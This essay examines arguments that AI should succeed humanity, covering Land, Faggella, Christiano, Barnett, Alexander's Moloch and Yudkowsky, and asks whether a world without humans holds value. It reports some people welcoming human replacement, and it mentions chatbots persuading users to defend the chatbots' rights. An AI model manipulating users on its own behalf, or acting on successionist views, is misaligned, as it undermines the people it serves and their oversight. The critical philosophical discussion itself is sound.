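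Another argument in the notes, which doesn't depend on the physics, is that a society that tries many things at once should adapt better than one under central control, because planners work with simple models of a complicated world. This is a respectable case for markets, but it has nothing to do with whether humans should give way to machines. Verdon's wish for growth can still lead him to odd conclusions, as Land's does. Mother Jones quotes him calling charity a waste because, unlike a corporation, it is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". By this standard, a soup kitchen that fed everyone who was hungry and then closed would have failed.

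### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a worthy successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes this as an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If a machine could carry the flame further and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, he thinks it would be silly to insist on the old torch. In a blunter post, quoted by Kulveit, he says that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on earth.

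The word "worthy" makes Faggella's view more demanding than Land's. Faggella would have to count a brilliant machine that felt nothing as a failure, because it would not carry on consciousness. He calls what he ultimately wants to expand "potentia", his own term. Using a new term avoids the absurd results of maximizing entropy or complexity, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a particular machine is worthy. Whether machine experience would have any value is a separate question.

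In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. A Vox reporter attended but was allowed to name only the keynote speakers. Other attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said he did not mind if humans died out, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

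Vox concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. The symposium shows that at least one person working at a leading laboratory holds it, and that others there were interested enough to come. But people go to meetings for many reasons, and Carson went to disagree. Some guests wanted to upgrade humanity instead of replacing it. Vox gives no count of how many people at any company want humans replaced, and traces no product or law to the idea. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that he thinks his side is a tiny minority. A few people in the right jobs could still matter a great deal, but one would have to show what they did there.

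### Andreessen's promise

Vox also includes Marc Andreessen among the technology leaders who have come round to these ideas. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists e/acc thinkers among its patron saints and takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. But Andreessen, unlike Land, says that this machine works for people. He writes that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and according to Mother Jones he considers innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". Kulveit points out that the manifesto also adapts lines from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. In those lines, too, the forces of the unknown are supposed to bow before man.

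Andreessen and Land can therefore support the same policy for opposite reasons. But if AI were clearly pushing people aside, Andreessen would by his own standards have a reason to slow down, and Land would not. Andreessen says in his manifesto that this will never happen, but he needs to answer the argument that competition could leave people with too little power to remain masters of their technology. The fact that we have always been masters doesn't answer it, because people have never had to compete with machines that could do all their work.

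### Successors on conditions

Someone can reject all of this enthusiasm and still think that some AIs with values unlike ours would be acceptable heirs. In 2018, Christiano asked which ones might be. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

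In Christiano's best example, which he admitted was far-fetched, people simulate an earth on which intelligent life evolves much as it did here. They test whether that civilization would treat others kindly, then give it control of the real world. Its members would not share all our values, but he thought we might owe them roughly what we would hope for in their place. He guessed that a future with an unaligned AI that flourished on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, though more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before making any irreversible choice.

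He also warns against moving from sympathy for a machine to trust in its plans. If an AI can suffer, people should not mistreat it, but that gives them no reason to welcome whatever it does to the galaxy. We owe kindness to many people we would not want to govern us. Companies could also train an AI to seem lovable, so that anyone who doubted it would look heartless. Kulveit similarly argues that chatbots already persuade some users to defend the chatbots' rights, without having made any visible progress in moral philosophy.

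Matthew Barnett is more hopeful. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he replies to Christiano that the AIs people build will learn largely from human data, so their values are unlikely to be as alien as a love of paperclips. Even an AI that did want to make paperclips might get pleasure from making them, as a person might from a luxury watch, and the person's wish does not seem much nobler to Barnett. He also thinks consciousness may arise easily in complex minds, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans.

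Barnett concludes that if only the total amount of well-being counts, whoever has it, aligning AI with human preferences may make little difference. Most people don't aim to fill the universe with happy beings either, and he expects them to spend the wealth from aligned AI mostly on themselves and their families. Christiano has a good answer to part of this, which is that a civilization that happens to be conscious while it pursues something else may produce far less happiness than one trying to produce it. But Barnett could fairly reply that most humans aren't trying to do that.

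Barnett says that extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and he values alignment because it would help to prevent that. He also wants AI to be developed faster because it might save living people from disease and ageing. If he underestimates the risk of extinction, the same concern for living people is a reason to slow down.

According to Kulveit, people who argue for succession often defend the modest claim that some kind of successor might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the successors we are likely to get will be good. Christiano avoids this mistake by making his approval depend on tests that no existing AI has passed. Barnett comes closer to making it, but he gives checkable reasons for thinking that the likely successors would have value.

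The table compares these views. Entries with an asterisk are inferences from the reasons each person gives.

| | What it values | Must humans disappear? | A failed successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Intelligence that keeps improving itself | No, but he expects it and accepts it | A powerful mind devoted to one petty goal |
| Moravec | The continuation of our line in a stronger form | No, though people should eventually bow out | A machine that inherits nothing from us* |
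| Sutton | Room for new minds to grow up and act freely | No | A mind that people never allow to grow up* |
| Verdon | The growth of civilization, intelligence and consciousness | No, but biology has no special claim | A "zombie", or a civilization that stops growing* |
| Faggella | Consciousness, including kinds beyond ours | No, but keeping them is not the aim | A machine that feels nothing* |
| Andreessen | Abundance for people | No, people stay in charge | Any machine that masters people* |
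| Christiano | What people would value after long reflection | No | An automated PepsiCo |
| Barnett | The well-being of any mind, and the lives of people now alive | No, and their deaths would be a great loss | A civilization with no experience or preferences that matter* |

None of them holds a view that requires humans to disappear. They disagree about how much it would matter if humans did, and about what would have to remain.

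### Why do such ideas spread?

Kulveit thinks that successionism spreads because it relieves a painful conflict. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, and almost nobody wants to see himself as a villain. People are also saddened by the prospect of becoming obsolete, and they like to be on the winning side of history. The story that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes all of this discomfort and lets the people building it see themselves as heroes. Kulveit compares the process to evolution. People keep combining old ideas, such as guilt about the environment, opposition to prejudice and faith in progress, and the combinations that comfort the most people spread furthest. AI systems may now spread some of these ideas too, because a chatbot that convinces users it deserves moral concern is more likely to keep their attention.

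This could all be true and successionism could still be correct, since a belief that people hold because doubting it would be unbearable may still be true. Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that his essay is about why it spreads, and he leaves the arguments against it to an appendix. One reader objected that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement, whose members also get to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the "doom" side and had made notes for an essay on it.

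Kulveit's account is also hard to test, since he offers no survey or experiment. It suggests that successionism should be more common among people who work closely with advanced AI, because he expects the conflict to be strongest in them. But the same pattern would appear if people who already liked the idea were more likely to take such jobs. Surveying the same people before they joined a laboratory and again a few years later would be a better test. Moravec doesn't fit the theory well, because he published *Mind Children* in 1988, when robots had trouble crossing a room and hardly anyone who built them felt guilty about their work.

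## In what sense do critics call these values misaligned?

Kulveit explains why people like the idea of AI succeeding us but leaves open whether anything is wrong with the idea. Many critics answer with a term from AI research and call Land's values misaligned. A machine is misaligned with a person or group when it pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and the critics think the same is true of techno-capital and its supporters.

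The critics argue that economic growth is a stand-in for other things people value. People began to want growth because it brought food, medicine and free time, and it is easier to measure than any of these. As long as they all rise together, aiming at growth does about as much good as aiming at those things directly. The critics argue that this stops being true when growth, or intelligence, becomes the only aim and a powerful process increases it as far as possible.

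Suppose that the people of a village care about grain and free time, and have 16 waking hours a day to divide between them. If they work *w* hours, they get *w* baskets of grain and 16 − *w* hours of leisure. Grain is worth little to people with no time to enjoy it, and leisure is worth little to the starving, so let the value of a day be

*w* × (16 − *w*)

The day is worth 28 with two hours' work, 64 with eight, 48 with twelve, and nothing with sixteen. An overseer who counted only baskets would see steady progress throughout. He would be right for the first eight hours, so a long record of growth making people better off does not show that more growth always will. After that his aim conflicts with the villagers' aims, though it might suit a grain merchant. Calling an aim misaligned is therefore not very informative unless we also say whom it is misaligned with.

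### Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepts most of Land's account of competition, but he makes the fullest case that these values are misaligned in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed their children, is to blame for the world's prisons and smokestacks. Alexander thinks that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that no person is in charge.

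He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens might hate this and still obey, because the others will kill anyone who stops alone. Milder versions are common. When families compete for houses near good schools, a second parent may take a job to help pay for one. Once every family has done this, they live in the same houses as before and see less of their children.

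Alexander also explains why competition has not already ruined everything. There are still spare resources, human bodies can stand only so much, and laws and customs hold people to agreements. Companies also have to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia will lose its American customers if its beans get too bad, and its pickers if it treats them too badly. Profits therefore roughly track what customers and workers want, but the connection is easy to break. If the owners discover a pesticide that raises yields and makes unsuspecting customers ill, they have a reason to use it. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the pickers' wishes stop affecting profits. Alexander expects technology to weaken all these restraints, until competition has removed art, love and philosophy, and finally consciousness.

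Land could agree with nearly all of this. He calls the forces that reward some societies and punish others Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", and thinks people should conform to them. Alexander replies that what evolution favours has no moral authority, and gives parasitic wasps as an example. He also argues that conforming doesn't keep a society safe, because one that gives up whatever slows it down will soon have to give up something else. He likens these forces to demon gods, and thinks Land has learned several important things about summoning them but missed the most important, that people should never do it.

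Alexander thinks Land went wrong by overlooking the orthogonality thesis. But Alexander's rejection of Land's future doesn't depend on that thesis, because even if every winner came to want intelligence above all, art and love would survive only where they helped produce more of it.

He also distinguishes a rival mind from a competitive process. A mind that wanted the universe for itself might still agree to leave people one galaxy, but in a competition there is nobody to make or keep such a promise. He compares this to rats overrunning an island, which don't set aside a corner for rats who would rather make art. A civilization with the whole sun's power could spare enough energy for humanity, but this is comforting only if some mind or agreement controls that civilization.

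Alexander's remedy is a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition permanently. The Gardener is a singleton in Bostrom's sense and carries the same danger.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls the whole picture too gloomy and suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. This is plausible as long as people do the buying. If some coffee drinkers will pay extra for beans from a plantation that treats its pickers well, that plantation can survive among crueller ones. But an algorithm that buys coffee won't pay extra for good treatment unless someone programs it to.

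One of Alexander's own examples also shows competition failing to work as predicted, because a way of life with fewer births can still win by persuading other people's children. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families, has calculated that if its couples have eight children each and everyone else has two, it could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations. But about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents.

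### An economy that serves nobody

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post "inspired by" Land, Alexander imagines economic growth becoming completely separate from human wants. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then software replaces the inventor and the chief executive, robots replace the workers, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the mother disappears, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

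If every company went the same way, the economy could still build mines, factories and perhaps spaceships, and it would grow quickly by standard measures even if no humans remained. In a simple version with only two companies, one makes steel and the other makes mining robots. They could go on trading these with each other until they had covered the planet with both.

Alexander doubts that such loops would form easily. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. But small errors could compound. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its final customers, and each layer serves the one below it 99% as well as it should, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original purpose remains. At 95% per layer, less than 1% remains. These figures are illustrative, and real customers would notice much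 sooner if their cars stopped arriving. Alexander expects superintelligence to arrive before an economy like this could develop.

The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks growth is enough. It is less effective against Land, because an automated economy might keep getting more intelligent, and then he would not call it pointless.

### Companies as badly aimed machines

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that machines of this kind already surround us. He begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be so clever and never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are capable of asking, but capitalism doesn't reward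 them for it and leads them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

One of Chiang's examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang concludes that technology billionaires fear a ruthless superintelligence because they imagine it behaving as they do. He would rather people worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

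Land also thinks of capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence, so he and Chiang have noticed the same resemblance. Alexander accepts the resemblance too, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). For example, Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on this knowledge. Alexander rejects the inference that fears about AI are therefore absurd, however. He compares it to saying that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because it would resemble a star. He is right, but Chiang's main target was capitalism, as several of Alexander's readers pointed out, and the resemblance still counts against capitalism.

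Chiang hopes that companies will have a moment of insight and rethink how they do business. But a company that did this alone would lose ground to rivals that didn't. His other proposal, regulation, is more promising because it binds the rivals too. Regulation would get harder, though, as automation made companies less dependent on people.

Later, in a New Yorker essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, Chiang asked what progress means "if it doesn't include better lives for people who work". For Land, progress means more capable machines, whether or not anyone is better off.

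### How fragile is value?

Replacing human values with a stand-in would be less serious if it cost people only a part of what they care about. Yudkowsky thinks it could cost them everything. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that a future which has not inherited human morals in reliable detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines three minds that each have nearly all of our values:

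- One lacks only boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feeling of discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether the discoveries, lovers and friends are real.
- The third makes real discoveries, but nothing in it is conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how its parts combine. Suppose it has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If the total is their average, a future that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest is still worth 0.9. If the parts multiply, as grain and leisure did in the village, the same future is worth nothing. A future that scores 0.9 on every part is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses value as a product of factors in *Better Futures* (2025), where he argues that a near-ideal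 future is fragile.

Yudkowsky's examples support multiplication to different degrees. Many people would agree that a universe with no consciousness is worth nothing, whatever else happens in it. Endless repetition is a less clear case, because someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could say that the billionth replay is as good as the first, as long as it feels as good. That view may be wrong, but Yudkowsky's description of the case doesn't prove it.

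People often reply that Yudkowsky's view is narrow-minded, and that minds quite unlike ours might find great value in their own pursuits. Yudkowsky says he would be delighted by a galaxy full of incomprehensible beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but he doesn't expect one to appear unless something that wants roughly that outcome works to bring it about. A person who hopes for strange and wonderful successors is relying on her own human idea of what is wonderful. If she discards that idea, she is left with what he calls "perfect noise".

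Yudkowsky's fiction suggests that he overstates the need for minds to inherit human values. In his story *Three Worlds Collide*, people meet two alien species whose morals developed independently of ours. One species eats its own children, and the humans are horrified on the children's behalf, evidently because they think these lives matter. So minds could have lives worth caring about without getting their values from us, if a history like ours had given them feelings and attachments of their own. A machine that has learned from human writing might acquire these too, but one that had won a contest for resources could easily have none.

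### Maximizing a single quantity

Some people try to avoid human narrowness by choosing a goal that sounds neutral, such as complexity. Brains, forests and cities are all more complex than a lump of rock. But maximizing the standard mathematical measure of complexity gives a surprising result. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print "0" a million times. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them.

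The strings with the highest complexity are random ones. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So the share of strings that any program can shorten by more than *k* bits is less than

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 1 / 2ᵏ

With *k* at 20, this is less than one in a million. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. English prose, however, has patterns that let a good compression program shrink it to about a quarter of its size. Anyone who wanted to maximize complexity should therefore replace the contents of every digital library with random data.

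A better measure might not give noise a high score. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly how long a near-shortest program takes to produce its result. Static has little depth because the program just copies it out, and a million zeros also have little. Living things plausibly have a lot, since evolution took billions of years to produce them. But a computer could also achieve great depth by running a long enough calculation that nobody cares about, so logical depth still leaves out whatever makes a forest better than that calculation.

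It is tempting to say that "maximize intelligence" would fail in the same way if anyone could define it. In fact Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, offered a definition in 2007. They score a machine by adding up how well it would do in every computable environment:

score = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*)

Here *μ* is an environment, *K*(*μ*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and *V*(*μ*) is the machine's expected reward there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

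A machine that acted at random would score badly under this definition, so valuing intelligence doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion that noise is valuable, as valuing complexity does. But the definition measures only how good a machine is at getting rewards, whatever the rewards are for. The machine with the highest score could succeed at almost anything, and the score doesn't indicate what it would choose to do.

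Someone who wants to maximize intelligence also has to decide whether to count the total across all minds or only the level of the most intelligent one. If the total counts, the best plan might be to fill space with copies of one excellent mind, all having the same thought. If only the highest level counts, everything else in the universe is a resource for a single thinker. Land's idea of a mind that keeps improving itself fits the second option better, though he doesn't define the goal precisely enough to decide between them. Neither plan sounds as attractive as "more intelligence" does in the everyday sense of the word.

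### Can intelligence produce new values?

Land's defenders have a better reply than a definition. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace grants that human values are fragile, but denies that all value must be. lumpenspace thinks people who fear AI often confuse the claim that humans are no longer at the centre of events with the claim that the universe has become a void.

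This is a fair correction to Yudkowsky's boldest sentence, as his own examples of aliens suggest. But it shows only that a good future without human values is possible, not that one is likely enough to justify giving up humanity's future for the chance of it.

lumpenspace's second reply is that intelligence, unlike a drive to make paperclips, gives rise to new values. One could object that lumpenspace's examples, such as abstract mathematics and the Large Hadron Collider, are just peacocks' tails, old drives for display in modern dress. lumpenspace answers that this is the point, because in a clever enough animal an old drive doesn't stay what it was. If human intelligence has done this, a greater intelligence might invent pursuits as far beyond mathematics as mathematics is beyond grooming.

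History supports the claim that intelligence creates new pursuits, but not all of them have been improvements. Alexander describes looking down at Las Vegas from a tall building and thinking it glorious that people could create such a thing, and shameful that they had. The city exists because clever people found a weakness in how brains respond to gambling, and a place where the law let them profit from it. No philosophy called for its replica of ancient Rome or its white tigers. Novelty alone therefore doesn't distinguish valuable pursuits, such as mathematics, from ones like slot machines.

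A superintelligence also may not want much novelty. Yudkowsky argues that most powerful minds would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. A standard problem in statistics supports his argument. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with fixed odds that he doesn't know. He has to try them all to find the best one, but each pull on a worse machine costs him money. Under a good strategy, the number of pulls on worse machines grows only with the logarithm of the total. If he makes 50 such pulls in the first thousand, he will make only about 100 in the first million, so their share falls from 5% to 0.01%. A mind that explored this way would have almost no use for novelty in the long run.

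But the result assumes that the odds stay the same. If someone keeps installing better machines, the gambler has to keep exploring, and lumpenspace expects rivals to have this effect. So Land's side has the stronger argument as long as serious competition continues, but Yudkowsky does once one mind has won. However, Alexander expects serious competition to strip out everything that doesn't help a mind win. The novelty that survives would mostly be in weapons, factories and research methods.

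### Misaligned with whom?

Land openly acknowledges that his values conflict with most people's, so this criticism would hardly trouble him. In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, the writer Wolf Tivy recalls telling Land that the system should go on serving human purposes, and Land politely called him a monkey socialist. The criticism is more damaging to Andreessen, who promises that the techno-capital machine works for us.

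Humans also don't share a single set of values. A devout monk and a professional gambler would design very different universes. If a small error in a goal can ruin the future once a superintelligence pursues that goal to the limit, then a superintelligence that served one person might ruin the future for everyone else. The argument that makes Land's goal look dangerous therefore also counts against letting any one person's values determine the future, including those of Land's critics. It counts much less against arrangements in which no one's goal is pursued to the limit and people with different values can each keep some of what they want.

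If Land's Pythia is misaligned with us, we are also misaligned with it, and it could object with equal justice that humans waste matter on things like gardens and bedtime stories. People don't need to win that argument before they defend themselves. Someone who loves her children has a reason to oppose a process that would leave them nowhere to live, even if she can't prove that their lives are worth more than the machine's thoughts.

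Tivy adds that competition doesn't oblige people to side with the likely winner. Living things have usually succeeded by looking after their own interests, and a person who devotes himself to the worldwide growth of intelligence may lose out to rivals who don't. This is a good use of Land's argument from selection against his own advice. But Tivy also tells readers to build up their own power and leave the long-term fate of mankind to God. If everyone did that, they would end up in the competition that Alexander describes, in which each family takes a second job and nobody gets a better house. Effective resistance requires some cooperation.

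The charge of misalignment therefore gives most people a good reason to oppose what Land welcomes, but it doesn't show that he is mistaken to welcome it. To show that, critics would have to establish either that his goal is bad by some standard beyond what humans happen to want, or that he can't hold it consistently.

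## Could a world without humans contain anything good?

If nothing in a world without humans could be good, Land would be mistaken to welcome one, whatever he happened to want. An easy case suggests that something could. If every person vanished tonight, otters would still play in the rivers tomorrow, and their lives could go well or badly for them. Land's future has machines in it rather than otters, though, and a lot depends on what those machines are like. Four imaginary worlds, all without people or animals, separate the possibilities:

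- The Empty World has mountains, seas and perhaps forests, but nothing in it has a mind.
- The Unfeeling World is full of machines far more capable than people ever were. They run mines, prove theorems and build spaceships, but they feel nothing.
- The Flourishing World has equally capable machines that have experiences and live well.
- The Suffering World has equally capable machines that have experiences and live in misery.

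### Good for someone and good absolutely

A thing is good for a person, animal or other being when it benefits them, and good absolutely when it makes the world better, whether or not anyone benefits. What is good for someone is usually also good absolutely. A blanket is good for a man sleeping in a doorway, and most people would also say it is good that he has one. But something can be good for someone without being good absolutely. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), the Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard observes that a steely heart is good for someone who hopes to make a living as an assassin, yet nobody has to help him acquire it. It is harder to say whether something can be good absolutely without benefiting anyone. The Empty World is a test case, because nobody there can benefit from anything.

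The philosopher G. E. Moore thought the phrase "good for" was confused. On his view, calling something good for someone could only mean that the thing is good absolutely and she has it, or that it is good absolutely that she has it. Korsgaard replies that carrots are good for rabbits because of what rabbits need. If a carrot were simply a good thing, and a rabbit benefited by having it, then a cat would benefit from having a carrot too.

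Moore could reply that a carrot is only a means to health, and that it doesn't make a cat healthy. Korsgaard's other example, friendship, is harder for him to answer because people want friends for their own sake. Friendship does nothing for a solitary animal like a tortoise, so it seems to be good for certain kinds of creature rather than good in itself. (She admits in a footnote that a tortoise called Mzee did befriend an orphaned baby hippopotamus.) She concludes, as she had in *The Relational Nature of the Good* (2013), that being good for someone comes first, which makes goodness a relation between a thing and someone it is good for.

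### Two worlds that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian author of *The Methods of Ethics*, also thought that nothing was good except in relation to human life, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He believed nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He knew that a painter may not think about who will see the picture, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he argued that once people see the alternatives clearly, they will agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they make human lives happier or more excellent.

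Sidgwick gave weaker reasons for considering only human lives. He noted that most utilitarians count the pleasures of animals, and he set aside other non-human intelligences because nobody could yet discuss scientifically how our actions might affect them. His view therefore counts against the Empty World, but not obviously against the Flourishing World.

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore quotes Sidgwick and replies that he does consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody will see. He asks readers to imagine a world containing whatever they most admire, such as rivers, sunsets and stars, all in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they can, "simply one heap of filth". He stipulates that no human has ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore still thinks it is better that the beautiful one exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it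 if we could achieve nothing better. If he is right, beauty is good absolutely, and the Empty World could contain something good.

Someone who doubts Moore can admit to preferring the beautiful world but attribute the preference to the pleasure of imagining it. Readers have to picture a sunset from some viewpoint, so they observe the world themselves even though Moore forbids them to put an observer in it. His description of the ugly world also relies on human reactions, since he fills it with whatever is "most disgusting to us". A list of every atom's position would describe each world just as fully, yet it is hard to care which of two such lists is true. Moore could answer that the list hides the beauty, as a list of ink dots would hide a portrait. The doubter's explanation therefore weakens Moore's case without refuting it.

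Moore gradually gave up the case, as the philosopher Roger Lamb (2018) recounts in *The Last Man*. Later in *Principia Ethica*, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible beside that of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience.

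### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described a case that leads many people back towards Moore's original view. The last man alive after the collapse of the world system destroys every animal and plant he can reach, though painlessly, "as at the best abattoirs". Routley was attacking a principle he thought lay at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. If "others" means other people, the principle implies that the last man does nothing wrong. Routley thinks the last man plainly does wrong, and concludes that the principle is false.

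Lamb points out that this argument is about what the last man may do. Routley did not say in 1973 that forests or animals have value in themselves, although later readers often took that to be the point. To show that the Empty World could contain something good, the argument needs the further claim that the last man's act is wrong because it leaves a worse world behind, but there are other ways to explain why it seems wrong.

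One possible explanation is that we are condemning the man's character, because he seems to be destroying things for the sake of it. Routley tried to rule this out with a second story, in which radiation has left all humans unable to have children. The last people humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep everyone too busy to brood about extinction. Routley thinks they still behave badly, and their motives can't be the reason.

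But both stories involve killing animals, and a painless death can still be bad for an animal that would otherwise have lived for years. Someone who believes that everything bad must be bad for someone can therefore condemn the last man for harming the deer. A better test would be a case with no animals, in which the last woman on a planet burns down its only remaining forest for warmth when a dead tree would have been enough. Some people will still think she does wrong, but the intuition is likely to be weaker.

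Routley's colleague Stanley Benn offered another version without animals. Suppose the human race is certain to perish next Christmas Day. Benn thought that anyone who cared about art would feel an additional regret if some great works were going to be destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this feeling, but even those who do needn't conclude that a painting is good when nobody exists to care about it. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two questions: whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether its value depends on anyone's interest in it. A woman can love a painting for its own sake, not just for the pleasure it gives her, even if it would be worth nothing in a universe where nobody had ever cared about anything. Her love gives her a reason now to be sorry that it will burn, and the same may be true of people who love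 forests.

Don Mannison, another early critic, held that a world without anyone to value things is a world without values. He asked what Routley could say to people who don't share his intuition about the last man, since a survey showing that most people share it would not prove it correct. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and his co-author Val Routley answer critics who tie value to human beings by definition. They argue that such a definition can't settle anything, because the ordinary meaning of "value" doesn't limit it to humans, and anyone may reject a definition that adds the limit.

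Both replies seem right, so we can't settle by intuition or definition whether the Empty World contains anything good. Any good it does contain is probably slight. Moore conceded in 1903 that some effects on conscious beings should always take priority over mere beauty.

### Is value always value to someone?

Writing about the people who want AI to succeed us, Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that value does not come from a cosmic vantage point and is "always value to someone". She adds that "we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the universe would prefer machines. It might also seem to show that a world without us would contain nothing of value, but that depends on which of two claims a reader takes from it:

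- The beneficiary claim is that a good world must contain beings for whom things go well.
- The resident claim is that only someone who lives in a world can judge whether it is good.

The resident claim doesn't follow from the beneficiary claim. A dying woman can judge that peace would be better than war for her young grandchildren, although she won't live to see either. Whether she is right depends on how their lives go. She doesn't have to be there, and they don't have to judge anything themselves, just as milk is good for a baby who has no opinion about it. Similarly, a person today can judge that things would go well for the machines in the Flourishing World. She might be wrong about what benefits a machine, as someone who offered a carrot to a cat would be wrong about cats, but even a mistaken judgment would be about what is good for the machines.

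Korsgaard's more careful version keeps the two claims apart. She holds that everything good is good for someone, and that goodness came into existence with life. She also thinks people still need the idea of something's being good without qualification, because they use it to say what is worth bringing about. In her example, one world has enough resources for everybody and another has an overcrowded, violent population, with no individual living in both. Neither world is better for any particular person. Korsgaard therefore asks which of them somebody ought to create, and answers that a creator would owe the best possible world to "whoever gets created". This creator doesn't live in either world, so Korsgaard accepts the beneficiary claim while rejecting the resident claim. (How far people can compare worlds with different inhabitants is a further problem.)

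On the beneficiary claim, the Empty World and the Unfeeling World contain nothing good, because they contain nobody for whom anything could be good. The Suffering World contains beings whose lives matter, but their lives go badly. The claim doesn't rule out good in the Flourishing World, because its machines would be valuable to themselves, just as Samuel says we are valuable to ourselves.

Someone might object that a machine can't be a "someone." Korsgaard says she has in mind, at least primarily, humans and animals, and she treats the idea that a clean filter is good for an air conditioner as an analogy. A clean filter seems to matter only because people want cool air, and nothing seems to matter to the air conditioner itself. If that is the reason for the objection, it excludes only machines that have no point of view. To exclude the Flourishing World, the objector would have to show that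 no machine could have experiences or interests of its own, which is a claim about minds rather than value.

### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom describes an Unfeeling World in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a society of economic miracles in which nobody is left to benefit, and calls it a Disneyland without children.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already explained how such a place might come about. He supposes that people learn to run detailed copies of human brains as software, and that these copies compete for work. One copy finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic program than to do its own sums. It then hires a language program to express its thoughts, and finally an executive program to make its decisions. Copies that insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient, so they lose business to the others. Eventually the economy may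 consist of specialised programs trading with one another, none of them conscious.

Bostrom compares these programs to companies and states. Most people assume that a company has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, so they feel no guilt about closing it when it is no longer useful to anyone. A society made entirely of such things would be "uninhabited", however clever it was. Bostrom objects to the machines' lack of experience, not to their having replaced biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. He therefore has no objection of this kind to the Flourishing World.

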